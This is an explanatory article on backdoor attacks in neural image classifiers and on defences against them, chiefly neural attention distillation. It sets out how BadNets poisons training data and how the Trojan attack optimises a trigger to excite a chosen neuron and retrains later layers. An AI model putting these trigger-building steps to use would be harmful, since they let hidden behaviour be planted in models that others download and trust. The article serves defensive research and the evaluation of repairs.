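# Neural attention distillation and trigger inversion as backdoor defences, and why they suit a single fixed trigger such as Trojan

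## Backdoors and the Trojan attack

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs about as well as one without a backdoor, but when a photograph has a certain small square in the corner, it gives whatever label the attacker chose. Backdoors are dangerous because training a large network is expensive, so many users download a trained model or pay someone else to train one, and nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code.

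A user who suspects a model has a backdoor can throw the model away or try to repair it. Neural attention distillation repairs the suspect network by continuing to train it while pulling its internal activity towards that of a partly cleaned copy. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger by optimisation, and the defender then trains the network to ignore what the search finds. Both methods plausibly work best against a single strong pattern that is the same on every input, and the Trojan attack of 2018 seems the obvious example. Whether this is true depends on how that attack builds its trigger and on how little a defender can see.

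### The corner square

In *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2019) built one of the earliest backdoors, starting from a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random share of the training images, added a few bright pixels to the bottom-right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a wrong label they chose. Then they trained the network on the original and altered images together. They had first checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so an unaltered digit could not set off the backdoor by accident. Poisoning 10% of the training data was enough to implant the backdoor.

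The bright pixels are the trigger. The target label is the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. In one run, a 1 with the bright pixels had to be classified as a 5. Later researchers copied the attack with small variations. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the repair of that name, used a 3-by-3 checkerboard in the same corner.

Gu and colleagues ran the attack for all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The backdoored networks misclassified between 0.45% and 0.67% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.5% for the clean network. When the trigger was present, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

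Researchers report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's intended label. The attacker wants both to be high. The digit networks had roughly 99.5% clean accuracy and at least 99.91% attack success. The defender wants to bring the attack success rate near zero without lowering clean accuracy.

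A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee a healthy model, because a repair can break the link to the target label and still leave the triggered image with some other wrong label. For this reason Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that pits many attacks against many defences, also count robust accuracy: the share of triggered inputs that get their true label back. They use a combined score too, the defence effectiveness rate:

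$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ACC}}$ are the drops in attack success rate and clean accuracy that the defence causes. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that removes a perfect backdoor without lowering clean accuracy scores 1.

### What the defender has to work with

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) described a threat model that most later work on repairing models has kept. The user sends off training data and a description of the network's architecture, and gets back trained weights. The attacker can do anything in between, including adding poisoned examples, changing the training settings and writing weights by hand. The user holds back a set of clean, correctly labelled data and accepts the model only if it does well on it. A backdoored model passes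 because nothing in the set contains the trigger.

In later papers the clean set is small. Li and colleagues give the defender 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like, where it appears or which label it leads to.

Researchers can measure the attack success rate because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a real defender has no triggered inputs and so can't compute it. In the *Fine-Pruning* experiments, for instance, the backdoor abruptly stopped working once enough neurons (the network's individual units) had been deleted, and *Fine-Pruning* notes that a defender can't tell where that threshold lies. The defender can measure only clean accuracy, which the attacker took care to preserve.

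The defender could train a new network from scratch, but anyone able to do that probably would not have bought or downloaded the model. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg report that fully training AlexNet, an older image classifier, takes more than six days, while continuing to train the finished network took them less than an hour.

### How the Trojan attack builds its trigger

BadNets needs an attacker who can tamper with the training data, but *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that works without the original training data. The attacker downloads a published model, alters it and puts it back online. For example, a self-driving network could be altered to make a U-turn whenever a special roadside sign appears.

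Liu, Ma and colleagues looked for a trigger to which the network already responds strongly, because they found that stamping an arbitrary logo on some images and retraining the network to output the target label hardly works. An unfamiliar logo changes the activations of most neurons slightly and about equally, so retraining has to increase a great many weights before the logo affects the output, and this spoils the network's ordinary behaviour.

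The attacker begins with the shape, which can be a square, a ring or the outline of a logo. In the mathematics the shape is a mask $M$, a grid the size of the input with ones where the trigger will go and zeros elsewhere. Next comes a neuron in one of the inner layers. Some neurons barely react whatever the attacker does to the pixels, and these tend to be the ones with weak connections, so the attacker takes the neuron $t$ with the largest total of absolute weights coming in from the layer before:

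$$\arg\max_t \sum_j |W_{j,t}|$$

The attacker then tunes the pixels, starting with random values in the trigger region and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, adjusts the input, not the weights, to reduce $(v - f_t(x))^2$, where $f_t(x)$ is the neuron's value on input $x$ and $v$ is a high value that the attacker wants it to reach. Multiplying each step by $M$ confines the changes to the chosen shape. In the paper's example, which uses a face-recognition network and a trigger shaped like the Apple logo, the neuron's value is 0.1 for the plain logo and 10 after tuning.

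The attacker must then link the excited neuron to the target label. This takes training examples that the attacker doesn't have, so the attacker generates them. For each label, the attacker starts from an average of many public face photographs and adjusts it until the network assigns that label with high confidence. The resulting images seldom look like the person, but they work for retraining. The attacker uses each one twice, once unaltered with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label, and retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. In the worked example, the weight from that neuron to the target label grows from 0.5 to 1, and other weights leading to the target label shrink to compensate, so that the network doesn't start assigning that label to ordinary faces.

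The choice of neuron affects how well the attack works. In one comparison on the face network, tuning the trigger's pixels for a randomly chosen neuron left its value at 0, while tuning them for the neuron picked by the selection rule raised its value from 0 to 107. The backdoor built with the random neuron worked on 47.4% of triggered images from the original dataset, and the one built with the selected neuron worked on 91.6%. Tuning the trigger directly for the target label's output neuron gave a success rate of only 18.7%, compared with 100% for an inner neuron in the same test.

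Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked five networks, which handled faces, speech, age, sentence sentiment and steering. On the face network, a trigger covering 7% of the image reduced clean accuracy by 2.6 points. It worked on 95.5% of the original images and on every face from an outside collection. Across the four classifiers, clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.35 points, and the mean attack success rate was 96.58% on the original data and 97.15% on outside data. The steering network outputs an angle instead of a label, and its error rose from 0.018 to 0.393 when the trigger sign was in view. They ran the attacks on a laptop without a graphics processor. The face network was the slowest, taking 13 minutes to make the trigger, about three and a half days to generate the training images, and under four hours to retrain.

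The attack's success depends on the trigger's size, opacity and shape. On the face network, a square covering 4% of the image worked on 71.5% of original images, and one covering 10% worked on all of them. An opaque trigger succeeded 98.8% of the time, and one that was 70% transparent succeeded 36.2% of the time. A watermark stretched across the whole picture succeeded only 59.1% of the time. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* attributes this to pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each region and so favours a compact patch. The attack uses the same patch for every input.

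Liu, Ma and colleagues suggested that defenders count a model's wrong answers for each label. A trojaned model's ordinary mistakes concentrate on the target label, whereas a clean model's are spread fairly evenly, so the count might expose a backdoor, though it would not remove it. The researchers also released several of their trojaned networks, including face models with square and watermark triggers, so anyone can test a defence on them.

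### Other things that go by the name

The "Trojan" attack tested in defence papers often differs slightly from the original. In *TrojanZoo*, another benchmark, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) implement a version that fixes the trigger's shape and position and optimises its pattern to excite neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. This is close to the original, but the attacker then retrains the network much as in BadNets, with triggered and relabelled training images. Li and colleagues did the same when they tested attention distillation, adding an optimised 3-by-3 square to 5% of the real training data.

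The benchmark versions keep the optimised patch but drop most of the original attack. In the 2018 attack, the attacker has no real data and retrains only the later layers, so the link from neuron to target label has to be in those layers. When a network is trained end to end on poisoned images, the backdoor can be in any layer. The triggers also differ in size, since a 3-by-3 square covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. A defence that removes the benchmark's Trojan may well remove the original too, but success on the benchmark doesn't establish that.

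The word "trojan" can also refer to backdoors in general, as when Pang and colleagues call any backdoored network a "trojan model". The TrojAI contest, in which entrants try to detect backdoors in a pool of more than 10,000 models, uses it the same way. Capitalised, "Trojan" means the attack by Liu, Ma and colleagues and the benchmark versions derived from it.

### Why clean fine-tuning is a weak remedy

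The simplest repair is clean fine-tuning, which trains the suspect network a little more on the small clean set. This often fails to remove the backdoor, and Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg explained why in terms of which neurons are active.

Gu and colleagues had already noticed, in a backdoored traffic-sign detector, groups of neurons that fire if and only if the trigger is in the picture. Suppose such a neuron computes $a = \max(0, w \cdot x + b)$, the most common kind of unit. On clean inputs $w \cdot x + b$ is negative and the output is zero. The gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the neuron's weights, which determines how far training moves them, is

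$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \cdot \mathbb{1}[w \cdot x + b > 0] \cdot x$$

and the middle factor is zero for every clean input. The weights leading out of the neuron multiply $a$, which is zero, so their gradient vanishes too. Clean images can't correct a neuron that they never switch on. *BAN* (2024), a later paper on detecting and removing backdoors, gives the same reason in brief: clean data does not activate the backdoor.

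Users who adapt a downloaded model to a new task face a similar problem. Liu, Ma and colleagues took a trojaned age-recognition network and retrained its last two layers on clean data to recognise gender. The retrained network was 76.2% accurate on ordinary faces and 56.0% accurate on faces with the trigger. An untampered network retrained the same way scored 74.8%.

Experiments on fine-tuning as a deliberate defence have had mixed results. The table lists the results from *Fine-Pruning* and *Neural Attention Distillation* alongside those from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023). The Blended attack mixes a faint picture into the whole image.

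| Tested by | Backdoor | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg | Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0% |
| Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg | Speech, added noise | 77% | 43.5% |
| Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg | Traffic signs, sticky note | 99.1% | 92.1% |
| Li and colleagues | BadNets | 100% | 17.18% |
| Li and colleagues | Trojan | 100% | 71.76% |
| Zhu and colleagues | BadNets | 93.79% | 1.70% |
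| Zhu and colleagues | Trojan | 99.99% | 35.50% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Blended | 97.71% | 82.22% |

Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor completely, and a defender has no way of knowing when. In both studies that tested Trojan and BadNets, the Trojan backdoor survived fine-tuning much better. Nothing in ordinary training looks like a Trojan patch, but Li and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning may have removed the BadNets backdoor by accident. It shifted the training images at random and filled the gaps with black, and the black edges may have looked enough like the BadNets checkerboard for the network to unlearn it.

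Neurons that stay silent on clean inputs don't fully explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that the same sunglasses backdoor, trained with different settings, can use neurons that clean inputs also activate. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built an attack that forces this overlap. If silence were a backdoor's only protection, fine-tuning should work better against the overlapping kind. It did for traffic signs, where 41.9% of overlapping attacks still succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 92.1% of ordinary ones. For speech it worked slightly worse, with 52.0% of overlapping attacks succeeding, compared with 43.5% of ordinary ones.

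When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a network with the Blended backdoor, the gradients were small for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and about as small for neurons with no part in the backdoor as for those most involved in it. This is probably because the network already fits the clean data, so there is almost no error left to correct. Wu and colleagues found support for this in the odd result that fine-tuning often removed heavily poisoned backdoors better than moderately poisoned ones. In the case they examined, a network with 5% of its training data poisoned was already 99% accurate on the clean images set aside for fine-tuning. With 10% poisoned, it was only 92% accurate, so fine-tuning had more error to correct and changed the network much more.

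Fine-tuning on more clean data doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes fine-tuning runs that used all the available clean samples, to rule out a shortage. The error on clean images fell steadily, yet the weights stayed in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where the trigger still works. Fine-tuning minimises the error on clean images alone. The defender also wants a low error on triggered images with their correct labels, but can't compute that error without the trigger.

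## How neural attention distillation works

A backdoored network makes few errors on clean images, so there is little for clean fine-tuning to correct. Neural attention distillation (NAD) also trains the network to reduce the differences between its internal activity and that of a partly cleaned copy. According to *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), NAD was the first defence to use knowledge distillation against backdoors.

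### Attention maps

Knowledge distillation trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Engineers mostly use it to shrink models, because a small network that imitates a large, accurate one ends up more accurate than if it were trained on the labels alone. Usually the student copies the teacher's output probabilities. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, trained the student to copy a map of where in the image the teacher's internal activity is strongest.

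A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image classifiers, outputs a stack of grids. Each grid, or channel, holds the response of one learned feature detector at every place in the image. With $C$ channels of height $H$ and width $W$, the layer's output $F$ is a block of $C \times H \times W$ numbers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis assumed that a large activation, positive or negative, means that the neuron matters for that input. They therefore collapsed the stack into one grid by squaring every number and adding up the channels:

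$$\mathcal{A}(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

This is the attention map, with one number per image position. In a face-recognition network, the middle-layer maps were highest around the eyes, nose and lips, and the top-layer maps covered the whole face. Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared image classifiers and found that the maps of the more accurate ones had peaks where those of the weaker ones had none.

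These maps are unrelated to the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that take both images and text, makes the same distinction and concludes that NAD can't be applied directly to the language part of such a model.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis showed that copying a larger model's attention maps can help train a smaller one. On CIFAR-10, their small network had an error of 8.77% when trained alone, 7.93% when trained to copy the attention maps of a wider teacher, and 8.51% when trained to copy the teacher's full activations.

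NAD uses almost the same loss, but to remove a backdoor. Teacher and student normally have the same architecture and start from the same backdoored weights. The defender uses the teacher only because its backdoor is weaker, as it is no better at the task. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repair methods, calls this "knowledge filtering" because the student should keep the teacher's behaviour on clean images and lose the rest.

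### The procedure

The defender copies the suspect network and fine-tunes the copy on the small clean set for about ten epochs (passes through the data). Li and colleagues used a clean set of 2,500 images. The copy becomes the teacher, and the defender freezes its weights. The student is the original network, with its backdoor intact.

The defender then trains the student on the same 2,500 images. Each image goes through both networks, and the defender computes attention maps at several depths in each. Li and colleagues used a small network from the WideResNet family, whose layers fall into three groups, and took a map at the end of each group. At group $l$, the loss measures the distance between the teacher's map and the student's:

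$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}(F_T^l, F_S^l) = \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing each map by its length removes its overall strength, so only the pattern across the image counts. Zagoruyko and Komodakis had already found that the student's training depends on this normalisation.

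The total loss adds the distances at all $K$ groups to the ordinary classification error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}(F_T^l(x), F_S^l(x))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean set, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. $\beta$ is the weight on the attention term. BackdoorBench's *defense.nad* module uses a separate $\beta$ for each of three layers.

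Li and colleagues trained the student for ten epochs in batches of 64 images, or about 390 updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after every second epoch. They also randomly shifted and mirrored the images and blanked out a 9-by-9 square in each. Their plain fine-tuning baseline used the same alterations, so these can't explain why NAD did better. After training, the defender keeps only the student.

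### One step on four image positions

Suppose a layer's output covers only four image positions. For a clean image, the teacher's map is $(9, 1, 1, 1)$ and the student's is $(9, 1, 1, 9)$. Both networks respond strongly at the first position, where the animal in the photograph might be, but only the student responds strongly at the fourth.

The teacher's map has length $\sqrt{84} \approx 9.17$ and the student's has length $\sqrt{164} \approx 12.81$. After division, the maps are $(0.982, 0.109, 0.109, 0.109)$ and $(0.703, 0.078, 0.078, 0.703)$, and the distance between them is

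$$\sqrt{(0.982-0.703)^2 + 2(0.109-0.078)^2 + (0.109-0.703)^2} \approx 0.66$$

Most of this comes from the fourth position. The gradient of the distance with respect to the student's map is about $(-0.051, -0.006, -0.006, +0.052)$. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the student's response at the fourth position and raises it at the first by about as much. The first position rises even though both maps had a 9 there, because the student's 9 was too small a share of its whole map. A student map of $(18, 2, 2, 2)$ would have had no loss.

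A map value is a sum of squared activations, so the gradient on a single activation $a$ is the gradient on the map value times $2a$. If the student's map value of 9 at the fourth position comes from one channel with activation 3, the gradient on that activation is about $0.052 \times 2 \times 3 \approx 0.31$. Another channel at the same position with activation 0.1 would have a gradient of about 0.01, and one with activation 0 would have a gradient of 0, so training lowers the activation of 3 most. If training could change the activations directly, a single step of size 1 would lower the 3 to about 2.7 and the distance from 0.66 to 0.47. In practice, training changes the weights, and each weight affects many activations.

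In this example, the attention term also penalises the student when the loss from clean fine-tuning is close to zero. If the student gives the image's correct label a probability of 99%, the cross-entropy is only about 0.01, but the attention term is still $0.66\beta$.

The fourth position in the example is not the trigger, since no image in either stage of training contains the trigger. The loss therefore never measures how the student responds to it. Li and colleagues examined that response afterwards by adding triggers to test images and drawing the attention maps. In the backdoored networks, the maps at all three groups were strongest around the trigger. After NAD repaired the BadNets network, the last group showed almost no activity in the bottom-right corner, where the trigger was.

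### Why a partly cleaned teacher might clean its student

Training on clean images therefore changed the student's response to a patch that none of those images contained. Li and colleagues offer an explanation based partly on observation and partly on conjecture.

The NAD paper reports that fine-tuning weakens the trigger's effect in the teacher and strengthens the response of ordinary neurons. The evidence is a plot of one triggered image's activations in the last layer group, before and after fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the student inherits this partial cleaning through the attention maps, and that its own training on clean data removes more of the backdoor. It doesn't measure this accumulation directly, but one result fits it well. The Trojan backdoor largely survived clean fine-tuning, so a teacher made the same way was probably still badly backdoored, yet after NAD the attack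 worked on only 19.63% of triggered images.

A trigger's effect may be scattered over many channels, and the attention map collects it into one number per position by adding up the channels. Li and colleagues argue that backdoor neurons therefore receive extra gradient through the map "even when they are not activated by the clean data".

The mathematics doesn't support this for a completely silent neuron because, as the example showed, an activation of zero has zero gradient under the squared map. The argument can hold only for backdoor neurons that respond a little to clean images. It may hold for channels that are silent in one place and active in another, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. A change that lowers a channel's response to a patch of background would also lower its response to the same kind of pattern in the corner. This is plausible,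 but nobody in this literature seems to have traced it neuron by neuron.

A less specific explanation fits the numbers about as well. The network may lose much of what it had learned, including the backdoor, and then relearn from images and maps that give it no reason to restore the backdoor. NAD begins with a high learning rate and a strong extra penalty, and after one epoch with the squared-sum map, the student's clean accuracy had fallen from 85.86% to 47.25%. It recovered to 81.55% over the next four epochs. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* supports this explanation, since it suggests, based on its fine-tuning experiments, that defenders should push the repaired weights further from where they started. The survey also describes a variant of distillation that first reinitialises weights, damaging both the clean task and the backdoor, and then distils back only the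 clean task.

Both accounts hold only if the teacher is reasonably clean or the training is aggressive enough to compensate. The survey calls NAD's effectiveness "unclear" when fine-tuning has not removed the teacher's backdoor, and Zhu and colleagues found a case in which fine-tuning failed and barely changed the sizes of the weights.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, compares NAD with fine-tuning in two set-ups. In BackdoorBench's own framework, BadNets still worked on 1.5% of triggered images after fine-tuning and 1.4% after NAD. In the paper's own set-up, which kept the same settings but used a slightly different network and less poisoned data, it still worked on 37% after fine-tuning and 48% after NAD. In these tests, NAD succeeded only where fine-tuning also did.

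How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends heavily on the learning rate. Across fourteen BadNets models, Xu and colleagues found that the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 85.6% at a learning rate of 0.01, 61.3% at 0.02 and 1.8% at 0.05. Since the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, it keeps the backdoor if the learning rate is too low.

In a later replication, NAD's attention term added little to a longer round of fine-tuning. In the original experiments, the average success rate across six attacks was 37.36% after fine-tuning and 7.22% after NAD. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with the same six attacks and found 6.29% for fine-tuning and 5.70% for NAD. The replication's baseline kept fine-tuning the teacher for ten more epochs, and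 20% of the data was poisoned for five of the six attacks, compared with 5% to 10% in the original. The heavier poisoning may have made the backdoors easier to remove by fine-tuning, as it sometimes did in BackdoorBench.

Xia and colleagues think the attention term is weak because it compares each of the student's maps only with the teacher's map at the same depth. Their method adds a penalty on the distances between maps at different depths, which lowered the average attack success rate from 5.70% to 3.03%. Adding a term that trains each of the student's maps on all of the teacher's lowered it to 2.41%. SAGE, another successor that Huo and Wolter describe, aligns the maps of a network's deep layers with those of its shallow layers, on the theory that deep layers respond to fine details such as a subtle trigger.

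NAD reduces the network's attention to the original trigger patch, but that doesn't by itself show that it has removed the mechanism behind the backdoor. If it had, other patterns that use the same pathway should stop working too. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested this. After NAD, the original BadNets trigger worked on 8.92% of images, while alternative triggers made for the repaired network worked on 63.38%. It's hard to say how much of the 63.38% comes from the old backdoor, because an attacker can also find patterns that fool a network with no backdoor.

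### Why maps and not raw activations

Li and colleagues found that penalising differences between the two networks' attention maps reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 3.81%, while penalising differences between their raw activations left it at 98.44%. Clean accuracy was similar, at 81.85% with maps and 82.66% with raw activations.

Matching raw activations was less effective than matching attention maps, and far worse than fine-tuning without distillation, which reduced the BadNets attack success rate to 17.18%. The student kept its backdoor almost intact, even though the backdoor in the teacher it imitated had probably lost most of its strength. Training the two networks to agree on clean images evidently does little to make them agree on triggered ones.

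Li and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Clean images barely activate the backdoor neurons, so comparing those neurons one by one yields almost no correction. An attention map also has fewer numbers than the activations it is computed from, which makes it easier to match. In the last layer group of their network, 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid make 4,096 activations, while the map has 64 numbers. Matching every activation may also keep the student from changing enough to lose the backdoor. The teacher began as a copy of the student, so their activations on clean images are probably similar already, and a strong penalty on every difference would hold the student close to its starting weights, which contain the backdoor. None of these explanations has been tested separately.

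Li and colleagues compared four formulas for the attention map, which take the sum or the mean over channels of either the absolute activations or their squares. Squaring gives more weight to positions where a few channels respond strongly. For example, three channels with activations $(3, 0, 0)$ and three with $(1, 1, 1)$ both have a sum of absolute values of 3, but their sums of squares are 9 and 3. The table gives the results on BadNets after five epochs. Before the repair, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 85.86%.

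| Attention map | Attack success after NAD | Clean accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of absolute values | 12.28% | 81.50% |
| Sum of absolute values | 6.89% | 81.46% |
| Mean of squares | 4.60% | 81.30% |
| Sum of squares | 4.21% | 81.55% |

Li and colleagues chose the sum of squares because it did best, but their table is weaker evidence than it looks. The mean is the sum divided by the number of channels, and the loss divides every map by its own length, which cancels that constant, so the sum and the mean give exactly the same loss. If the code followed the formula, the gap between their results, 12.28% and 6.89%, is chance, and single runs can easily differ by five points. Squaring did better than not squaring in both pairs, so it probably helps a little. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found the sum-based formulas nearly equal when they used them to shrink models, with errors of 7.99%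 for absolute values, 7.93% for squares and 8.09% for fourth powers, and they chose squares for simplicity.

### Choosing the teacher

The standard recipe pairs a fine-tuned teacher with the untouched backdoored student. Li and colleagues compared it with three other pairings on CIFAR-10.

When the backdoored network was the teacher and the fine-tuned copy was the student, the attack success rate fell only slightly. It didn't rise, even though the teacher had a fully working backdoor, because the student copies the teacher only on clean images, which don't elicit the teacher's response to the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports something similar for language models, whose backdoors mostly fail to pass from teacher to student, and attributes this to how rarely the triggers occur in the text that people use for distillation. A backdoored teacher therefore does little harm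 to a clean student, but it also does little to remove a backdoor that the student already has.

Using fine-tuned networks as both teacher and student lowered the attack success rate drastically, which fits the idea that the cleaning accumulates.

The remaining pairing used the backdoored network as the student and a teacher trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data, so the teacher had never had a backdoor. This pairing cut the average attack success rate by more than 80%, and against Trojan it beat the fine-tuned teacher, which would make sense if the fine-tuned teacher still had much of its Trojan backdoor. But 2,500 images are too few to train a good classifier, and the student's clean accuracy dropped significantly as it copied a poor one. With 20% of the clean data the gap narrowed. The teacher trained from scratch left the student with an attack success rate 0.15 points lower than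 the fine-tuned teacher did, but with 2.5 points less clean accuracy. Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is still the better way to make a teacher. That seems right for an ordinary attack, but a defender who suspects a backdoor that resists fine-tuning might reasonably train the teacher from scratch and accept the loss of accuracy.

The teacher and student can have different architectures, because the loss compares attention maps rather than individual channels. Li and colleagues trained five teachers from scratch on 5% of the data and used each to repair the same BadNets student. In the names below, the first number is the network's depth and the second its width, so WRN-40-2 has 40 layers and twice the basic number of channels. The student was a WRN-16-1 with 85.65% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate before repair.

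| Teacher | Teacher's clean accuracy | Student's attack success after NAD | Student's clean accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-10-2 | 63.78% | 4.68% | 78.36% |
| WRN-16-1 | 61.21% | 4.55% | 74.53% |
| WRN-16-2 | 64.25% | 3.04% | 78.68% |
| WRN-40-1 | 63.35% | 2.95% | 78.87% |
| WRN-40-2 | 64.53% | 3.74% | 79.07% |

NAD worked with all five teachers, and the differences in attack success are too small to rank them. The students finished 13 to 16 points more accurate than their teachers, so a mediocre teacher didn't reduce its student's accuracy to its own level. That seems to depend on the attack or the implementation. Xia and colleagues ran NAD with four teachers trained on 5% of the data against a clean-label backdoor, one whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. The students' clean accuracy fell from 82.43% to between 60% and 67%, slightly below their teachers' 62% to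 69%. The attack success rate fell from 45.94% to between 6% and 8%, but a user might not accept such a large loss of accuracy.

### Beta, stopping and repeated rounds

The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping clean accuracy. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, raising it always lowered the attack success rate, but at $\beta = 50{,}000$ the student lost more than half its clean accuracy. They advise increasing $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below what the defender finds acceptable. A defender can follow this rule with only clean images. In their own experiments, though, they used a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. They used 20,000 for a full-contrast trigger in the centre of the image and 10,000 for fainter versions of the same trigger.

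These values are much larger than Zagoruyko and Komodakis's $\beta$, which is usually around 0.1, probably because the distance is scaled differently. Zagoruyko and Komodakis divide 1,000 by the number of positions in the map and by the number of images in the batch, which is equivalent to averaging the distance and multiplying it by 1,000. A $\beta$ in the thousands makes sense if the NAD code also averages. In the printed formula, a $\beta$ of 10,000 would turn the distance of 0.66 in the four-position example into a penalty of 6,600, and the classification error would hardly count. Anyone who implements NAD from the formula will probably need to tune $\beta$ again.

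Training for too long can undo some of the repair. Li and colleagues trained the student for 20 epochs, with a teacher fine-tuned for ten, and found that the student began to overfit to the teacher. The teacher is only partly clean, so a student that copies it too closely can copy its faults. Their remedy is to stop when accuracy on held-out clean images has not improved for a few epochs, which happened around the fifth epoch in their runs. A defender can apply this rule too, but it tracks clean accuracy, not the backdoor. In the run with the squared-sum map, the attack success rate was 1.36% after the first epoch, 9.81% after the second and 4.21% after the fifth, and a defender would not have seen these changes. The low first figure does not indicate a good repair, because the network was then misclassifying more than half of its clean images.

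Li and colleagues repeated the whole distillation on the repaired network five times in a test on BadNets. The attack success rate didn't fall any further, and in some rounds it rose by about two points. They hypothesise that one round already aligns the backdoor neurons with the ordinary ones, and that later rounds bring the network's activity back to the trigger. They have no direct evidence for this. The rise may not need an explanation, since two points is less than the gap between the two map formulas that should have given identical results. Repeating plain fine-tuning brought no improvement either. Once a network fits the clean images and its maps resemble the teacher's, both terms of the loss are small, so another round has little left to correct.

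## How well attention distillation removes backdoors

In the 2021 paper that introduced NAD, the method removed six backdoors better on average than any of the three other repairs tested. Later researchers have mostly found that it does about as well as fine-tuning. The results differ largely because of how each group set up its tests.

### The original experiment

Li and colleagues planted each backdoor in a WRN-16-1, the small network they also used as the student in their other tests. Five of the networks classified CIFAR-10 images, and the sixth classified German traffic signs from GTSRB, which has 43 classes.

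| Attack | Trigger | Share of training data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3-by-3 checkerboard in the corner | 10% |
| Trojan | 3-by-3 optimised square | 5% |
| Blend | Faint random pattern over the whole image | 10% |
| Clean-label | 3-by-3 grid in the corner, plus adversarial noise | 8% |
| SIG | Faint wave-shaped stripes over the whole image | 8% |
| Refool (traffic signs) | Reflection over the whole image | 8% |

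Li and colleagues optimised the Trojan square to excite the network's last fully connected layer. In a standard WideResNet that is the output layer, and Liu, Ma and colleagues had found in 2018 that triggers optimised for output neurons work poorly. The attack still worked on every triggered image, presumably because the network also trained on real poisoned photographs. Li and colleagues poisoned only 5% of the data to protect clean accuracy, but it was still the lowest of the six networks, at 81.24%.

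All four repairs used the same 5% of clean training data. Fine-tuning ran until it converged. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that clean images activate least, then fine-tunes the network. Li and colleagues deleted enough neurons for the final accuracy to match NAD's. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) uses clean data to train a path of networks between two sets of weights, and the defender keeps a network from partway along the path. Li and colleagues used the backdoored network for both ends and trained the path for 100 epochs.

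The table gives attack success rates for each repair, followed by clean accuracy before and after NAD, all in per cent.

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD | Accuracy before | Accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 | 85.65 | 81.17 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 | 81.24 | 79.16 |
| Blend | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 | 84.95 | 81.68 |
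| Clean-label | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 | 82.43 | 80.34 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 | 84.36 | 81.95 |
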